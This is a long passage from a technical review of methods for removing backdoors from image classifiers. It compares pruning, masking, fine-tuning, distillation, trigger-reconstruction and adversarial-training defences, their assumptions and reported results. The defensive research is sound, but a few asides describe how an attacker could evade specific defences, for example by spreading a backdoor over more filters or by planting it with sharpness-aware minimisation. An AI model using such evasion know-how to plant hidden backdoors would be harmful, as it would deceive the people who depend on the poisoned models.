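In its own paper, BNP did well against attacks that were not designed with it in mind. With 500 clean pictures on CIFAR-10, it reduced the ASR to 7.03% or less for all seven attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. It took 0.39 seconds, and ten clean pictures were enough against three of the attacks, including BadNets and Blended. The worst result was on Tiny ImageNet, where an attack that uses reflections as triggers still had an ASR of 23.79%.

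Dunnett and colleagues object that Zheng and colleagues show the mismatch for only one backdoor filter and do not give the distribution of K across all layers, so there is little evidence that the score separates filters in every layer. The objection is fair, but Zheng and colleagues partly address it in an appendix, where they plot K against each neuron's effect on the backdoor for some layers. The neurons that matter most to the backdoor score highest, but some harmless ones also score high.

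CLP needs no pictures at all. The same team, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reasoned that a trigger is a small change to a picture with a large effect, so the filters that detect it should be unusually sensitive to their input. The Lipschitz constant measures this kind of sensitivity. For a function g it is the smallest number L for which

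‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. An exact value is hard to compute for a filter deep in a network, but an upper bound follows from the weights alone. It is the filter's own largest singular value, which is the most that its weights can stretch any input, multiplied by the largest singular values of all the earlier layers. Filters in the same layer share that second factor, so CLP drops it and compares only the first. To save time, it also rearranges each filter's block of weights into a simple matrix, which makes the score an approximation.

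To check the idea, Zheng and colleagues used the trigger, which a defender does not have. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, they measured how much each channel's output changed, on average, when they added the trigger to a picture. They call this the trigger-activated change. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest, and most of those also had abnormally high CLP scores.

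Dunnett and colleagues conclude instead from the same plot that pruning may not be the best strategy. They accept that the score and the trigger-activated change are correlated, but point out that most filters react to the trigger at least a little, and that the filters do not form separate clean and backdoored clusters. This is their most important criticism because it applies to the hypothesis itself, and therefore to every method that removes whole filters.

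How much it matters that many other filters also react to the trigger depends on what a repair is supposed to achieve. On CIFAR-10, CLP reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.67 percentage points. Removing the outlier filters was evidently enough to stop those models from giving the attacker's answer. But Zheng and colleagues do not report recovery accuracy, so their results do not show whether the remaining filters still cause other errors on triggered pictures.

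### The cut-off in BNP and CLP

BNP and CLP turn their scores into decisions in the same way. Within each layer, they prune every filter whose score is above

cut-off = mean + u × standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of all the scores in the layer. The defender chooses u. Both papers use 3 on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, BNP uses 4 and CLP uses 5.

In a hypothetical layer of 64 filters, 63 score 0.1 and one scores 2.0. The mean is 0.13 and the standard deviation 0.24, so with u = 3 the cut-off is about 0.84 and the rule prunes the outlier. If eight of the 64 filters scored 2.0 instead, the mean would rise to 0.34 and the standard deviation to 0.63. The cut-off would then be about 2.2, so the rule would prune none of the eight.

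The high scores raise the cut-off meant to detect them, so more extreme scores would be no easier to detect. In any set of numbers, at most 1/(1 + u²) of them can lie more than u standard deviations above the mean. Out of 64 filters, that is at most six for u = 3, three for u = 4 and two for u = 5.

This limit protects clean accuracy, because the rule can never remove a large part of a layer. It also means that BNP and CLP can miss backdoor filters even when they separate clearly from the rest, as the eight filters in the example do from the other 56. The rule needs the backdoor to be concentrated in very few filters per layer, so an attacker who knows the rule has a reason to spread the backdoor more widely. The BNP paper assumes that backdoor neurons are far fewer than the channels in a layer, and the low ASRs suggest that this held for the attacks in the two papers.

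The best value of u also varies with the network. Zheng and colleagues found that CLP works well on most convolutional networks with u between 3 and 4, but that the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which would fail on the others. A defender who chose CLP because they had no clean images cannot check how a given setting affects accuracy.

### Pruning by a learned mask

The masking methods give each filter a score between 0 and 1 and multiply its weights by that score. Instead of calculating the scores with a fixed formula, they use an optimiser to search for the scores that do best on a test, which differs between methods.

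Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, started from an experiment without any triggers. They slightly increased or decreased the weights of every neuron in a network, choosing the changes that would cause the most errors on clean pictures. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under changes of the same size, and they misclassified most of those pictures as the attacker's target class. Wu and Wang attribute this to backdoor neurons, which are inactive on clean pictures but can be activated without the trigger by a small change to their weights.

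Their method, ANP, looks for a mask m that solves

minimise over m: α × L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) × max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

Here w and b are the network's weights and biases, and L is the loss on clean pictures. The maximum is over all changes δ and ξ of size at most ε. The first term keeps the masked model accurate. The second keeps it accurate under the worst small change to its weights, which pushes the mask towards zero for neurons that are easy to switch on. The optimiser alternates between finding the worst change and improving the mask. Finally, ANP removes every neuron whose mask value is below a threshold, 0.2 in the main tests, and leaves the others unchanged.

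Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) needs little data because it learns one mask value per neuron, and a ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons, compared with about 11 million weights. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ANP reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 3.98% for the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.47 percentage points.

Wu and Wang's other experiments show that sensitivity is an imperfect sign of a backdoor neuron. They tried to improve the search for the worst change by adding steps. Against the Blended attack, with changes of up to 40%, one step left an ASR of 0.46% and ten steps left 31.34%. With changes this large, many ordinary neurons also become sensitive, and ANP can no longer separate them from the backdoor neurons. With changes of up to 10%, ten steps did far better than one (0.90% against 65.19%). Like Li and colleagues, Wu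 and Wang do not claim that backdoor and ordinary neurons separate cleanly. They write that backdoor neurons are mixed in with others and suspect that some sensitive neurons are unrelated to the backdoor.

ANP also has trouble when data is scarce. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, found that with ten clean images from CIFAR-10, the changes to the weights no longer pointed towards the target class, and the repair failed. Dunnett and colleagues take about 100 images as the limit in this analysis and warn against applying that limit to other datasets. Chai and Chen's tables support the warning. On CIFAR-10, ANP still removed BadNets from a ResNet-18 with 50 images. On GTSRB, with one image from each of the 43 classes, it reduced the ASR of BadNets to 2.96%, but the ASR of a trigger shaped like a watermark remained at 46.52%.

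Chai and Chen's alternative is AWM, which Dunnett and colleagues write as AWN in places. It perturbs the pictures instead of the weights. In each round it searches for a single pattern Δ that causes as many errors as possible when added to all the clean pictures, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger. It then adjusts the mask so that the pattern loses its effect:

minimise over m: α × L(x; m·θ) + β × max L(x + Δ; m·θ) + γ × (sum of the mask values)

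The size of Δ has an upper limit. The third term lowers mask values so that the method acts more aggressively on suspicious weights. AWM keeps intermediate values such as 0.4 instead of rounding them to 0 or 1, which suits small networks, where removing a whole filter does more harm. The paper defines one mask value per weight, while Dunnett and colleagues describe one per filter.

With one clean picture per class on CIFAR-10, AWM reduced the ASR to between 8.66% and 10.68% for five attacks. Chai and Chen include pictures from the target class when they calculate ASR, so about 10% means the backdoor was fully removed, and their figures are not directly comparable with Wu and Wang's. AWM also lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 18 percentage points, from about 88% to as low as 69.94%.

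Dunnett and colleagues criticise the third term because it is a plain sum. A network with ten times as many mask values gets a penalty ten times as large, so a value of γ that suits one network may prune another too heavily. Chai and Chen's evidence only partly answers this criticism. They used one default setting on both datasets and tested four networks, and AWM removed nearly all the backdoors. When they varied γ, they found little effect over a wide range and lower accuracy when γ was too large, but this test covered only one attack with 500 pictures. It does not show whether the safe range depends on the size of the network.

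RNP, the method of Li, Lyu and colleagues, first damages the model on purpose. It trains the network to make as many errors as possible on clean pictures and stops when accuracy is close to random guessing:

maximise over θ: L(x; θ), which gives the damaged parameters θ̂

Clean pictures do not involve the trigger, so this should destroy the normal task and leave the backdoor largely intact. RNP then freezes the damaged weights and learns a mask over whole filters that restores as much accuracy as possible:

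minimise over m: L(x; m·θ̂)

RNP's recovery step adjusts only one number per filter, because adjusting every weight again would undo the damage from the first step. According to Li and colleagues, this restriction forces the network to reuse its dormant backdoor neurons to make up for the lost features, and the mask values of those filters fall towards zero. RNP then applies the mask to the original, undamaged model and prunes the filters with low values. Against BadNets, removing 41 neurons reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.20% in some cases.

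RNP's performance is better supported than this explanation for it. Li and colleagues say that the damaged model tends to assign every clean picture to the attacker's target class, which would show that the backdoor had survived. Dunnett and colleagues object that Li and colleagues' paper supports this claim with feature maps and does not test it across a range of settings. The maps come from one triggered picture in one ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. In the paper's experiments, RNP did better than ANP against nine of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and all five on a subset of ImageNet. These results are good evidence that the mask finds useful filters to remove, but they do not establish that the explanation is correct.

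### Adding parts instead of removing them

The last two methods keep every filter and add something that limits each one. Dunnett and colleagues consider this pruning only in a loose sense. It has an advantage if filters serve both the ordinary task and the backdoor, since a shared filter can keep working on ordinary pictures. Liu and colleagues raised this possibility in 2018, noting that a backdoor could depend on how strongly a neuron responds rather than on which neuron responds.

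MM-BD puts a ceiling on each channel. As Dunnett and colleagues describe it, the method starts from the observation that triggered pictures cause very large activations and make the model unusually confident, with a wide margin between its score for the top class and its next-highest score. If clean pictures never push a channel above 3 and the trigger pushes it to 20, a ceiling of 4 changes nothing for clean pictures and removes most of the trigger's effect. MM-BD learns the ceilings B from clean pictures:

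minimise over B: average of [output with ceilings − original output]² + λ × ‖B‖

The first term keeps the model's outputs on clean images close to their original values, and the second lowers the ceilings. ‖B‖ measures the overall size of the ceilings as the square root of the sum of their squares.

The survey's criticism of AWM's penalty applies here too, because ‖B‖ grows with the number of channels. The penalty also ignores differences in scale between layers, so layers with naturally large activations contribute more to it. The formula does not reward correct classification of triggered pictures. A more basic objection is that the MM-BD paper does not report whether these pictures return to their true class or how much of their activation the ceilings cut off.

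Neural Polarizer, or NPD, inserts one small layer near the end of the part of the network that extracts features. By the survey's account, the layer multiplies each channel by a learned number, and all the original weights stay fixed. Like AWM, NPD trains on pictures with an artificial trigger, but it computes a separate change for each picture, which is closer to how attacks such as Input-Aware work. Each change pushes the picture towards a guessed target class. NPD then trains the new layer on the sum of three weighted losses:

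- the ordinary loss on the clean picture
- −log(1 − p(guessed target)), which penalises the model for giving the changed picture the guessed class
- −log p(true class) − log(1 − highest p among the other classes), which rewards it for confidently giving the changed picture its true class

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a class. The third loss aims directly at what recovery accuracy measures.

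A defender who does not know the target class guesses that it is the model's second choice for each picture, and this guess is the method's weak point. For a stop sign, the second choice might be a warning sign while the attacker's target is a speed limit sign, and the layer would then learn to resist the wrong change. Dunnett and colleagues note that the NPD paper does not measure how often the second choice is the attacker's target.

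## Methods that retrain the model

Fine-tuning methods keep every part of the network and change its weights through further training. Newer methods such as D3 and MARTINI build on the same ideas as the ten that Dunnett and colleagues survey. Plain fine-tuning often leaves the backdoor in place, and most of these methods try to fix that.

### Why plain fine-tuning often fails

Plain fine-tuning continues ordinary training on clean pictures x with their correct labels y:

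minimise over θ: L(x, y; θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, compare this with the objective a defender would ideally use:

minimise over θ: L(x, y; θ) − L(x + trigger, target; θ)

The second term, the backdoor loss, is low when the model still assigns triggered pictures to the target class, so subtracting it trains the model to stop doing so. A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the target cannot compute this term. Plain fine-tuning leaves it out, and the remaining loss is the same whether or not the backdoor survives.

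The remaining term also has little effect, because the backdoored model already classifies clean pictures well. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor for 100 passes (epochs) through 5% of the training pictures. The ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. In the last convolutional layer, the gradients, which set the size and direction of each weight change, were tiny at the start of training. They were also no larger for the neurons most involved in the backdoor than for the others, and most weights barely changed.

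More clean data does not necessarily make fine-tuning more effective. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four backdoored models on all the available clean images, then measured the clean and backdoor losses along a straight line from the old weights to the new ones. For three of the four attacks, the backdoor loss was still low at the fine-tuned weights. When they extended the line past those weights, the ASR dropped considerably and clean accuracy hardly changed. Fine-tuning had apparently moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

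A backdoor can be harder to remove when fewer of the training images are poisoned. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, tested full fine-tuning and linear probing, which retrains only the final layer. With 10% or more of CIFAR-10 poisoned, linear probing reduced the ASR to below 5% for BadNets, Blended and SSBA. With 1% poisoned, BadNets still had an ASR of 100% after linear probing and 99.83% after full fine-tuning.

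Min and colleagues attribute this to the features, the numbers that the rest of the network passes to its final layer. In their plots of a Blended backdoor, pictures with the trigger formed a separate cluster at a poisoning ratio of 10% but mixed with the target class at 1%. Retraining the final layer can detach a separate cluster from the target class, but not one that overlaps with it.

Published results for plain fine-tuning disagree even under similar conditions. Against Input-Aware on CIFAR-10, with the same type of network and 5% clean data, Zhu and colleagues report a remaining ASR of 65.85% and Wei and colleagues report 1.72%. A fine-tuning result is therefore hard to interpret without the training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step.

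### Changing how fine-tuning moves the weights

Min and colleagues designed Feature Shift Tuning (FST) to address the overlapping features. They began with two simpler repairs, both of which replaced the final layer's weights with random numbers. One then trained the whole network. The other froze the final layer and trained only the rest, so that the features had to adapt to a layer that had never learned the backdoor. The table gives averages over four attacks at poisoning ratios of 1% and 0.5%.

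| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94.68% | 89.94% |
| plain fine-tuning | 92.61% | 74.36% |
| random final layer, all layers trained | 93.64% | 52.60% |
| random final layer, frozen | 91.81% | 15.11% |

Dunnett and colleagues go too far in summarising these experiments as showing that fine-tuning any combination of the layers was largely ineffective. The frozen random layer removed most of the backdoor, although it lowered accuracy by almost three percentage points, and the experiments covered only low poisoning ratios.

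FST also starts from a random final layer but trains everything, with a penalty that keeps the final layer from returning to its old weights:

minimise over θ and w: L(x, y; θ, w) + α × ⟨w, w_old⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

Here θ covers only the layers that produce the features, and w is the weights of the final layer. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the inner product, which multiplies each new final-layer weight by the corresponding old one and adds the results. For old weights of (3, 4), the inner product is 25 if the new weights are the same, 0 if they are (4, −3) and −25 if they are (−3, −4). Minimising it turns the final layer away from its old direction, so the features have to shift for the model to stay accurate. The condition on the right keeps the size of w constant, because otherwise the optimiser could keep lowering the inner product by enlarging the weights.

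FST needs only ten epochs, and Min and colleagues found that it still worked with 50 clean images. Dunnett and colleagues raise the same objection to FST as to AWM, that the best setting may depend on the size of the network.

D3, by Wei and colleagues, pursues the same aim more directly. In principle, it looks for the weights farthest from the backdoored ones that still keep the clean loss below a limit ε. In practice it solves

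minimise over θ: −distance(w, w_old) + λ × max(0, L(x, y; θ) − ε)

The first term rewards distance from the starting weights. The second is zero while the clean loss is below ε and grows above that. With the default ε of 0.1, the penalty starts roughly when the model's confidence in the right class drops below 90%. D3 measures distance only on the final layer, since moving every weight far from its starting point would overfit a small set of pictures. It also constrains the size of w, because multiplying all the weights by ten would create a large distance without changing the predictions.

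FST and D3 are more alike than their formulas suggest. If w has the same size C as the old weights, then

‖w − w_old‖² = 2C² − 2⟨w, w_old⟩

so the largest distance and the smallest inner product are the same thing. The differences are that FST starts from a random final layer, and that D3 ignores the clean loss as long as it is low enough.

Wei and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for distance. If the backdoored weights are at a minimum of the backdoor loss, that loss should rise roughly with the square of the distance from them. But a minimum can be flat in some directions, and the loss would barely rise along those. The experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-10, D3 reduced the ASR of Blended from 99.92% to 0.22% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.18 percentage points. However, in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) found steep drops in accuracy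 in single classes after repair with D3.

FT-SAM changes all the weights and relies on a different observation. Zhu and colleagues found that neurons involved in the backdoor tend to have larger weights than others. Their method combines fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing technique that looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small change:

minimise over θ: max L(x, y; θ + ξ), over all changes ξ with √(Σ (ξᵢ / θᵢ)²) ≤ ρ

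The inner maximum finds the change ξ that does the most damage, and the outer minimum trains the model to withstand it. The limit ρ applies to changes relative to each weight's size. A change of 0.2 to a weight of 2.0 uses as much of the allowance as a change of 0.01 to a weight of 0.1, so large weights can move further. Each training step has three parts:

1. Use one gradient calculation to estimate the most damaging ξ for the current batch of clean pictures.
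2. Add ξ to the weights and calculate the gradient there.
3. Remove ξ and use that gradient to update the original weights.

With FT-SAM, gradients were larger for neurons more involved in the backdoor, which did not happen in plain fine-tuning. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 2.47% after FT-SAM, compared with 38.81% after plain fine-tuning. FT-SAM also raised clean accuracy slightly.

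Dunnett and colleagues warn that the estimate of ξ may overfit when there are few clean pictures, which is plausible. They also note that ρ limits the size of each step but not the total change, so the weights can drift far from where they started. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that such drift may help remove the backdoor.

An attacker can prepare for FT-SAM by using sharpness-aware minimisation when planting the backdoor. The model then already sits in the kind of flat region that FT-SAM searches for, so FT-SAM is unlikely to move it far. Wei and colleagues tested this with the Blended attack. At the strongest setting, the ASR was 91.93% after FT-SAM and 2.74% after D3. This test is harder for FT-SAM than for D3, because the attack is designed to counter FT-SAM.

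### Learning from another model

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. It is usually used to transfer the abilities of a large model to a small one. When it is used to repair a backdoored model, the student should learn the normal task without the backdoor, but the defender has no clean teacher. NAD and BCU, which Dunnett and colleagues describe, deal with this problem in opposite ways.

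NAD makes its teacher by plain fine-tuning on the clean repair data, while the student is the original backdoored model. At each chosen layer, NAD condenses all the channels into one attention map, which shows where in the picture the network responds most:

A(x) = Σ |activation of channel i|^p, with p > 1

The power p gives strong responses more weight. NAD then trains the student with

minimise over the student's weights: L(x, y) + λ × average of Σ ‖A_teacher / ‖A_teacher‖ − A_student / ‖A_student‖‖

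where the sum runs over the layers and the average over the pictures. The first term keeps the student accurate, and the second makes its attention maps match the teacher's. Dividing each map by its size means that only the pattern counts, not how strongly the network responds overall.

Dunnett and colleagues point out the obvious weakness that the teacher may still have the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues' measurements mostly support this. In their tests, plain fine-tuning left ASRs of 82.22% for Blended, 93.89% for LF and 90.04% for SSBA. NAD did better but still left 55.04%, 75.47% and 70.77%. For Input-Aware, however, plain fine-tuning left 65.85% and NAD only 10.43%, so the student can end up much cleaner than a fine-tuned model.

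BCU uses the backdoored model itself as the teacher. The student is a copy in which BCU has replaced some of the weights with random numbers, with a larger share in the deeper layers. This damages both the normal task and the backdoor. BCU then trains the student to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities:

minimise over the student's weights: KL(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities)

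KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of difference that BNP uses. BCU first softens the probabilities with a setting called temperature, which makes the less likely classes count for more. If the training pictures contain no trigger, the student is never trained on the teacher's response to one, and it relearns only the normal task.

BCU needs no labels because the teacher supplies the answers. The images can also come from a different kind of dataset, provided they have the right dimensions. BCU relies on the random weights having damaged the backdoor enough, because its objective does not penalise a backdoor that survives.

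### Reconstructing the trigger

If the defender can find something that acts like the trigger, they can estimate the missing backdoor loss. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) starts from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. Getting the model to assign any picture to an ordinary class should take a large change, but for the target class, a change the size of the trigger is enough.

Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger with a pattern Δ, which contains the colours, and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

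changed picture = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

At a mask value of 1, the pattern replaces the pixel completely, and at 0 the pixel stays as it was. For each class t in turn, the method solves

minimise over m and Δ: L(changed picture, t) + λ × |m|

The first term is low when the model classifies the changed pictures as class t. The second is the sum of the mask values and keeps the trigger small. The method adjusts λ as it runs so that the trigger works on more than 99% of clean pictures. This gives one mask size per class, and an unusually small one suggests a backdoor.

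Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation to identify unusually small masks. Suppose a model's ten classes have mask sizes of 20, 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 110, 115 and 120.

1. The median size is 101, halfway between 100 and 102.
2. The distances from the median are 81, 11, 6, 3, 1, 1, 4, 9, 14 and 19, and their median is 7.5.
3. Multiplying by 1.4826, which makes the result comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, gives about 11.1.
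4. The class with size 20 scores 81 / 11.1, or about 7.3.

This class scores above the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse flags it. The class with a mask of size 120 has the next-highest score, about 1.7, but Neural Cleanse would ignore it even if it scored above 2, because the method flags only small masks.

The mean of these sizes is 95.5 and the standard deviation is 26.6, so a limit three standard deviations below the mean would be about 16 and would miss the class. The cut-off used in BNP and CLP has the same weakness. The median absolute deviation avoids this weakness because it hardly changes when a single value is extreme.

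In Wang and colleagues' main tests, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and all their clean counterparts scored below 2. The method wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 classes in a face recogniser, but these errors did little harm because repairing those classes too lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

Neural Cleanse repairs a model by pruning it or by retraining it with the reconstructed trigger, and later surveys attribute both methods to the paper. Wang and colleagues call the retraining unlearning, run it for one epoch and conclude that it works better than pruning. How well pruning works depends on how closely the reconstructed trigger matches the real one. In one face recogniser, a reconstructed trigger with a mask of size 311 had the same effect as the real trigger, which covered 3,481 pixels. After pruning, the reconstructed trigger worked 10.1% of the time and the real one 87.3% of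 the time. Unlearning reduced the real trigger's success rate to 3.70%.

Unlearning with the reconstructed trigger left attack success rates between 0.14% and 6.70% on four models with BadNets backdoors. Training for one epoch on the same amount of clean data without the trigger left rates above 93% on all four.

Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small. On GTSRB, it failed to detect square triggers larger than 14×14 pixels in 32×32 pictures. Faint triggers that cover the whole picture can be just as hard to detect. If an attacker mixes a second image into a 32×32 picture at 10% strength, the mask value is 0.1 at each of the 1,024 pixels, so the mask size is about 102. In the example above, a class with a mask of that size would be in the middle of the list.

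The method also assumes that few classes are targets. On GTSRB, detection became unreliable with more than eight target classes out of 43. The outlier test then fails, but the trigger reconstruction still works. When Wang and colleagues put a backdoor in every class and unlearned a reconstructed trigger for each one, the average ASR fell to 2.83%.

This dependence on detection makes results for Neural Cleanse erratic. On CIFAR-10 models with SSBA backdoors, Zhu and colleagues report that it left the ASR at 97.07% and clean accuracy unchanged, as one would expect if the test flagged nothing. Wei and colleagues report an ASR of 0.58% for the same attack and type of network. An average over several attacks may therefore combine near-complete repairs with cases where the method did nothing.

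*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) finds the smallest change to the model's internal representation that produces each class, flags the class with an unusually small change, and fine-tunes the model using that change. This avoids measuring the trigger in pixels, but the method still works only if the target class needs a much smaller change than the others.

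MESA and BAERASER train a generator, a network that produces many possible triggers instead of one. Dunnett and colleagues describe the generator as several smaller models that together approximate the range of triggers that work. To train them, the defender needs to know the target class and the trigger's position and approximate size. Someone who has only downloaded a model would rarely know any of these, so Dunnett and colleagues exclude both methods from their experiments.

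MESA then trains the model to ignore the generated triggers:

minimise over θ: λ × L(x, y; θ) + (1 − λ) × L(x + G, y; θ)

Both terms use the correct label y. The first preserves the normal task, and the second teaches the model to classify a triggered picture correctly. BAERASER uses a different objective:

minimise over θ: λ₁ × [L(x, y; θ) − L(x + G, target; θ)] + λ₂ × Σ cₗ × ‖θₗ − θₗ,old‖₁

The part in square brackets is the ideal objective from the start of this section, with a generated trigger in place of the real one. It pushes triggered pictures out of the target class but not towards their true class, so a model could do well on it and still have a low recovery accuracy. The last part keeps the weights of each layer l close to their old values, with cₗ setting how much each layer counts. D3 instead pushes weights away from their old values, but it has no trigger to identify which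 weights to change.

The subtraction also makes training unstable. The loss on clean pictures cannot fall below zero, but the loss being subtracted has no upper limit. It is about 4.6 when the model gives the target class a probability of 1%, and about 13.8 when the probability is one in a million. The optimiser can therefore keep lowering the total loss by making an already unlikely answer even less likely, while accuracy on clean pictures falls.

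### Reconstructing triggers that vary

*DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) searches for a transformation that turns clean pictures into triggered ones, because a single mask and pattern cannot describe a trigger that changes from picture to picture. An encoder taken from a network trained on ImageNet converts a picture into features. A small transformation layer alters these features, and a decoder turns them back into a picture. The layer divides the features into regions and applies a different filter to each, because some triggers, such as photo filters, change the centre of a picture differently from its edges.

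DECK trains the transformation with

minimise: L(new picture, target) + α × (λ₀ × content + λ₁ × structure + λ₂ × smoothness + statistics)

- The first term makes the suspect model assign the new picture to the chosen class.
- *Content* compares the features of the new and original pictures.
- *Structure* compares their visible shapes, using a standard measure of image similarity.
- *Smoothness* penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.
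- *Statistics* keeps each colour channel's average and spread close to those of ordinary pictures.

The last four terms keep the new picture recognisable, which matters because the next step trains the model to give it the original picture's label. DECK alternates between the two steps, updating the triggers as the model changes.

The search also finds triggers in models that nobody has attacked, so a reconstructed trigger does not prove an attack. In an ordinary ImageNet model, DECK found a change of colour tone that made the model classify 96% of the pictures of one kind of fish as a bird. This matters less for repair than for detection, because the model is better off without such a weakness whether or not an attacker planted it.

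DECK covers only triggers that spread over the whole picture. MARTINI, introduced in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks via Trigger Reconstruction and Model Hardening* (2026), extends the approach to fixed patches. Like DECK, it generates triggered pictures and retrains the model with their correct labels. Across 14 attacks, MARTINI reduced the average ASR from 96.56% to 5.17%, compared with 26.56% for the best of 12 other methods. In a test on CIFAR-10, MARTINI left an ASR of 1.41%, but removing any one of the four terms that limit the transformation raised this to between 32% and 43%.

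### Adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for small changes to clean pictures that fool the current model, trains the model to resist them, and repeats. It has no separate step for reconstructing the trigger. Defenders hope that a backdoored model's easiest mistakes involve the backdoor. The three methods below come from Dunnett and colleagues' survey.

PBE computes a separate change δ for each picture:

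maximise over δ: L(x + δ, y; θ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

PBE then alternates between training on the clean pictures and on the changed ones, both with correct labels. The search for these changes has no target class. PBE relies on the observation that a backdoored model tends to assign the changed pictures to the attacker's target anyway, while a clean model spreads them over all classes. Dunnett and colleagues note that the share going to the target never exceeded 61% in the PBE paper. The model therefore learns nothing specific to the backdoor from many of the changed pictures.

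I-BAU looks for one change that works on all the pictures at once, which is closer to a fixed trigger:

minimise over θ: max L(x + δ, y; θ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

AWM uses a similar search but adjusts a mask instead of the weights. Alternating directly between the two parts proved unstable, because the search seldom finds the best δ. I-BAU therefore corrects the gradient it uses to update the weights:

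gradient = (direct effect of θ on the loss) + (effect of θ on δ) × (effect of δ on the loss)

The last factor is zero if δ is the best change and the size limit does not restrict it. When the search stops early, the factor is not zero, and the added term accounts for how δ would shift as the weights change. Estimating that shift requires second derivatives. Dunnett and colleagues warn that this makes overfitting more likely, because the theory behind the estimate relies on a large training set and the defender has only a small one.

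SAU tries to separate likely triggers from ordinary adversarial examples by comparing two models. One is the model under repair, θ, and the other is an unchanged copy of the original backdoored model, θ_old. For each picture, SAU solves

maximise over δ: (λ₁ / 2) × [L(x + δ, y; θ) + L(x + δ, y; θ_old)] − λ₂ × JS(θ, θ_old), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The first part favours changes that make both models misclassify the picture. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two models' class probabilities for the changed picture differ, so subtracting it favours changes that lead both models to the same wrong class. Suppose one change makes the repaired model classify a stop sign as a warning and the original model classify it as a speed limit, while another makes both classify it as a speed limit. SAU gives the second a higher score. If a backdoor remains, the trigger should work in both models,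 whereas an ordinary adversarial example is more likely to affect them differently.

The comparison only helps once the repair is under way. At the start, the two models are identical, so JS is zero for every change and cannot filter any out. Early in training, ordinary adversarial examples should still fool both models in the same way.

SAU then updates the weights with

minimise over θ: λ₃ × L(x, y; θ) − log(1 − p(wrong class))

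where p is the probability that the repaired model gives to the wrong class for the changed picture. The second term applies only if the change did fool the model. Dunnett and colleagues describe it as restoring the correct class, but the formula only lowers the probability of one wrong class, and the model could shift to another. PBE and I-BAU do train on the correct label.

In Wei and colleagues' tests, SAU reduced the ASR of the Blended attack from 99.92% to 1.57% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.47% to 90.24%. I-BAU reduced the ASR only to 50.53% and lowered clean accuracy more, to 87.0%.

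### What each method assumes

| Method | Trigger | Target class | Clean repair data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | no explicit limit | not needed | labelled |
| FST | no explicit limit | not needed | labelled; worked with 50 pictures |
| D3 | no explicit limit | not needed | labelled; 5% of the training set by default |
| FT-SAM | backdoor neurons have large weights | not needed | labelled; 5% in the main tests |
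| NAD | plain fine-tuning weakens the backdoor | not needed | labelled |
| BCU | random resetting damages the backdoor | not needed | any pictures of the right dimensions, no labels |
| Neural Cleanse | small and the same for every picture | found by testing every class | labelled; usually 10% for unlearning |
| MESA, BAERASER | position and approximate size known | must be known | labelled |
| DECK, MARTINI | a change to internal features can imitate it | not needed in advance | labelled; 5% for DECK |
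| PBE, SAU | small change, may differ for each picture | not needed | labelled |
| I-BAU | small change, the same for every picture | not needed | labelled |

The methods in this table define a "small" trigger differently. Neural Cleanse adds up mask values, so it favours triggers that cover few pixels, however much they change them. PBE and I-BAU limit the square root of the summed squared changes. By that measure, changing every colour value in a 32×32 picture by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a size of about 2.8. A 3×3 patch that changes each value by 0.8 has a size of about 4.2, so it is the larger trigger for PBE and I-BAU, although it is the smaller one for Neural Cleanse.

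The same percentage of clean data can also mean different amounts on different datasets. On CIFAR-10, 5% of the training set is 2,500 pictures, or 250 per class, while on Tiny ImageNet it is 5,000 pictures but only 25 per class. Some recent methods need far less. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines retraining with pruning and reports effective repairs with 0.1% of the data, which would be 50 pictures on CIFAR-10.

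Most of these methods also assume that the clean pictures resemble the original training data. Wei and colleagues tested D3 with 2,500 artificially generated pictures that were deliberately close to those in CIFAR-10, and the ASR was 1.11% or lower for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. Song and colleagues cite other work in which a repair's success varied substantially with the source of the clean data.

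## The TrojanZoo comparison of 14 defences

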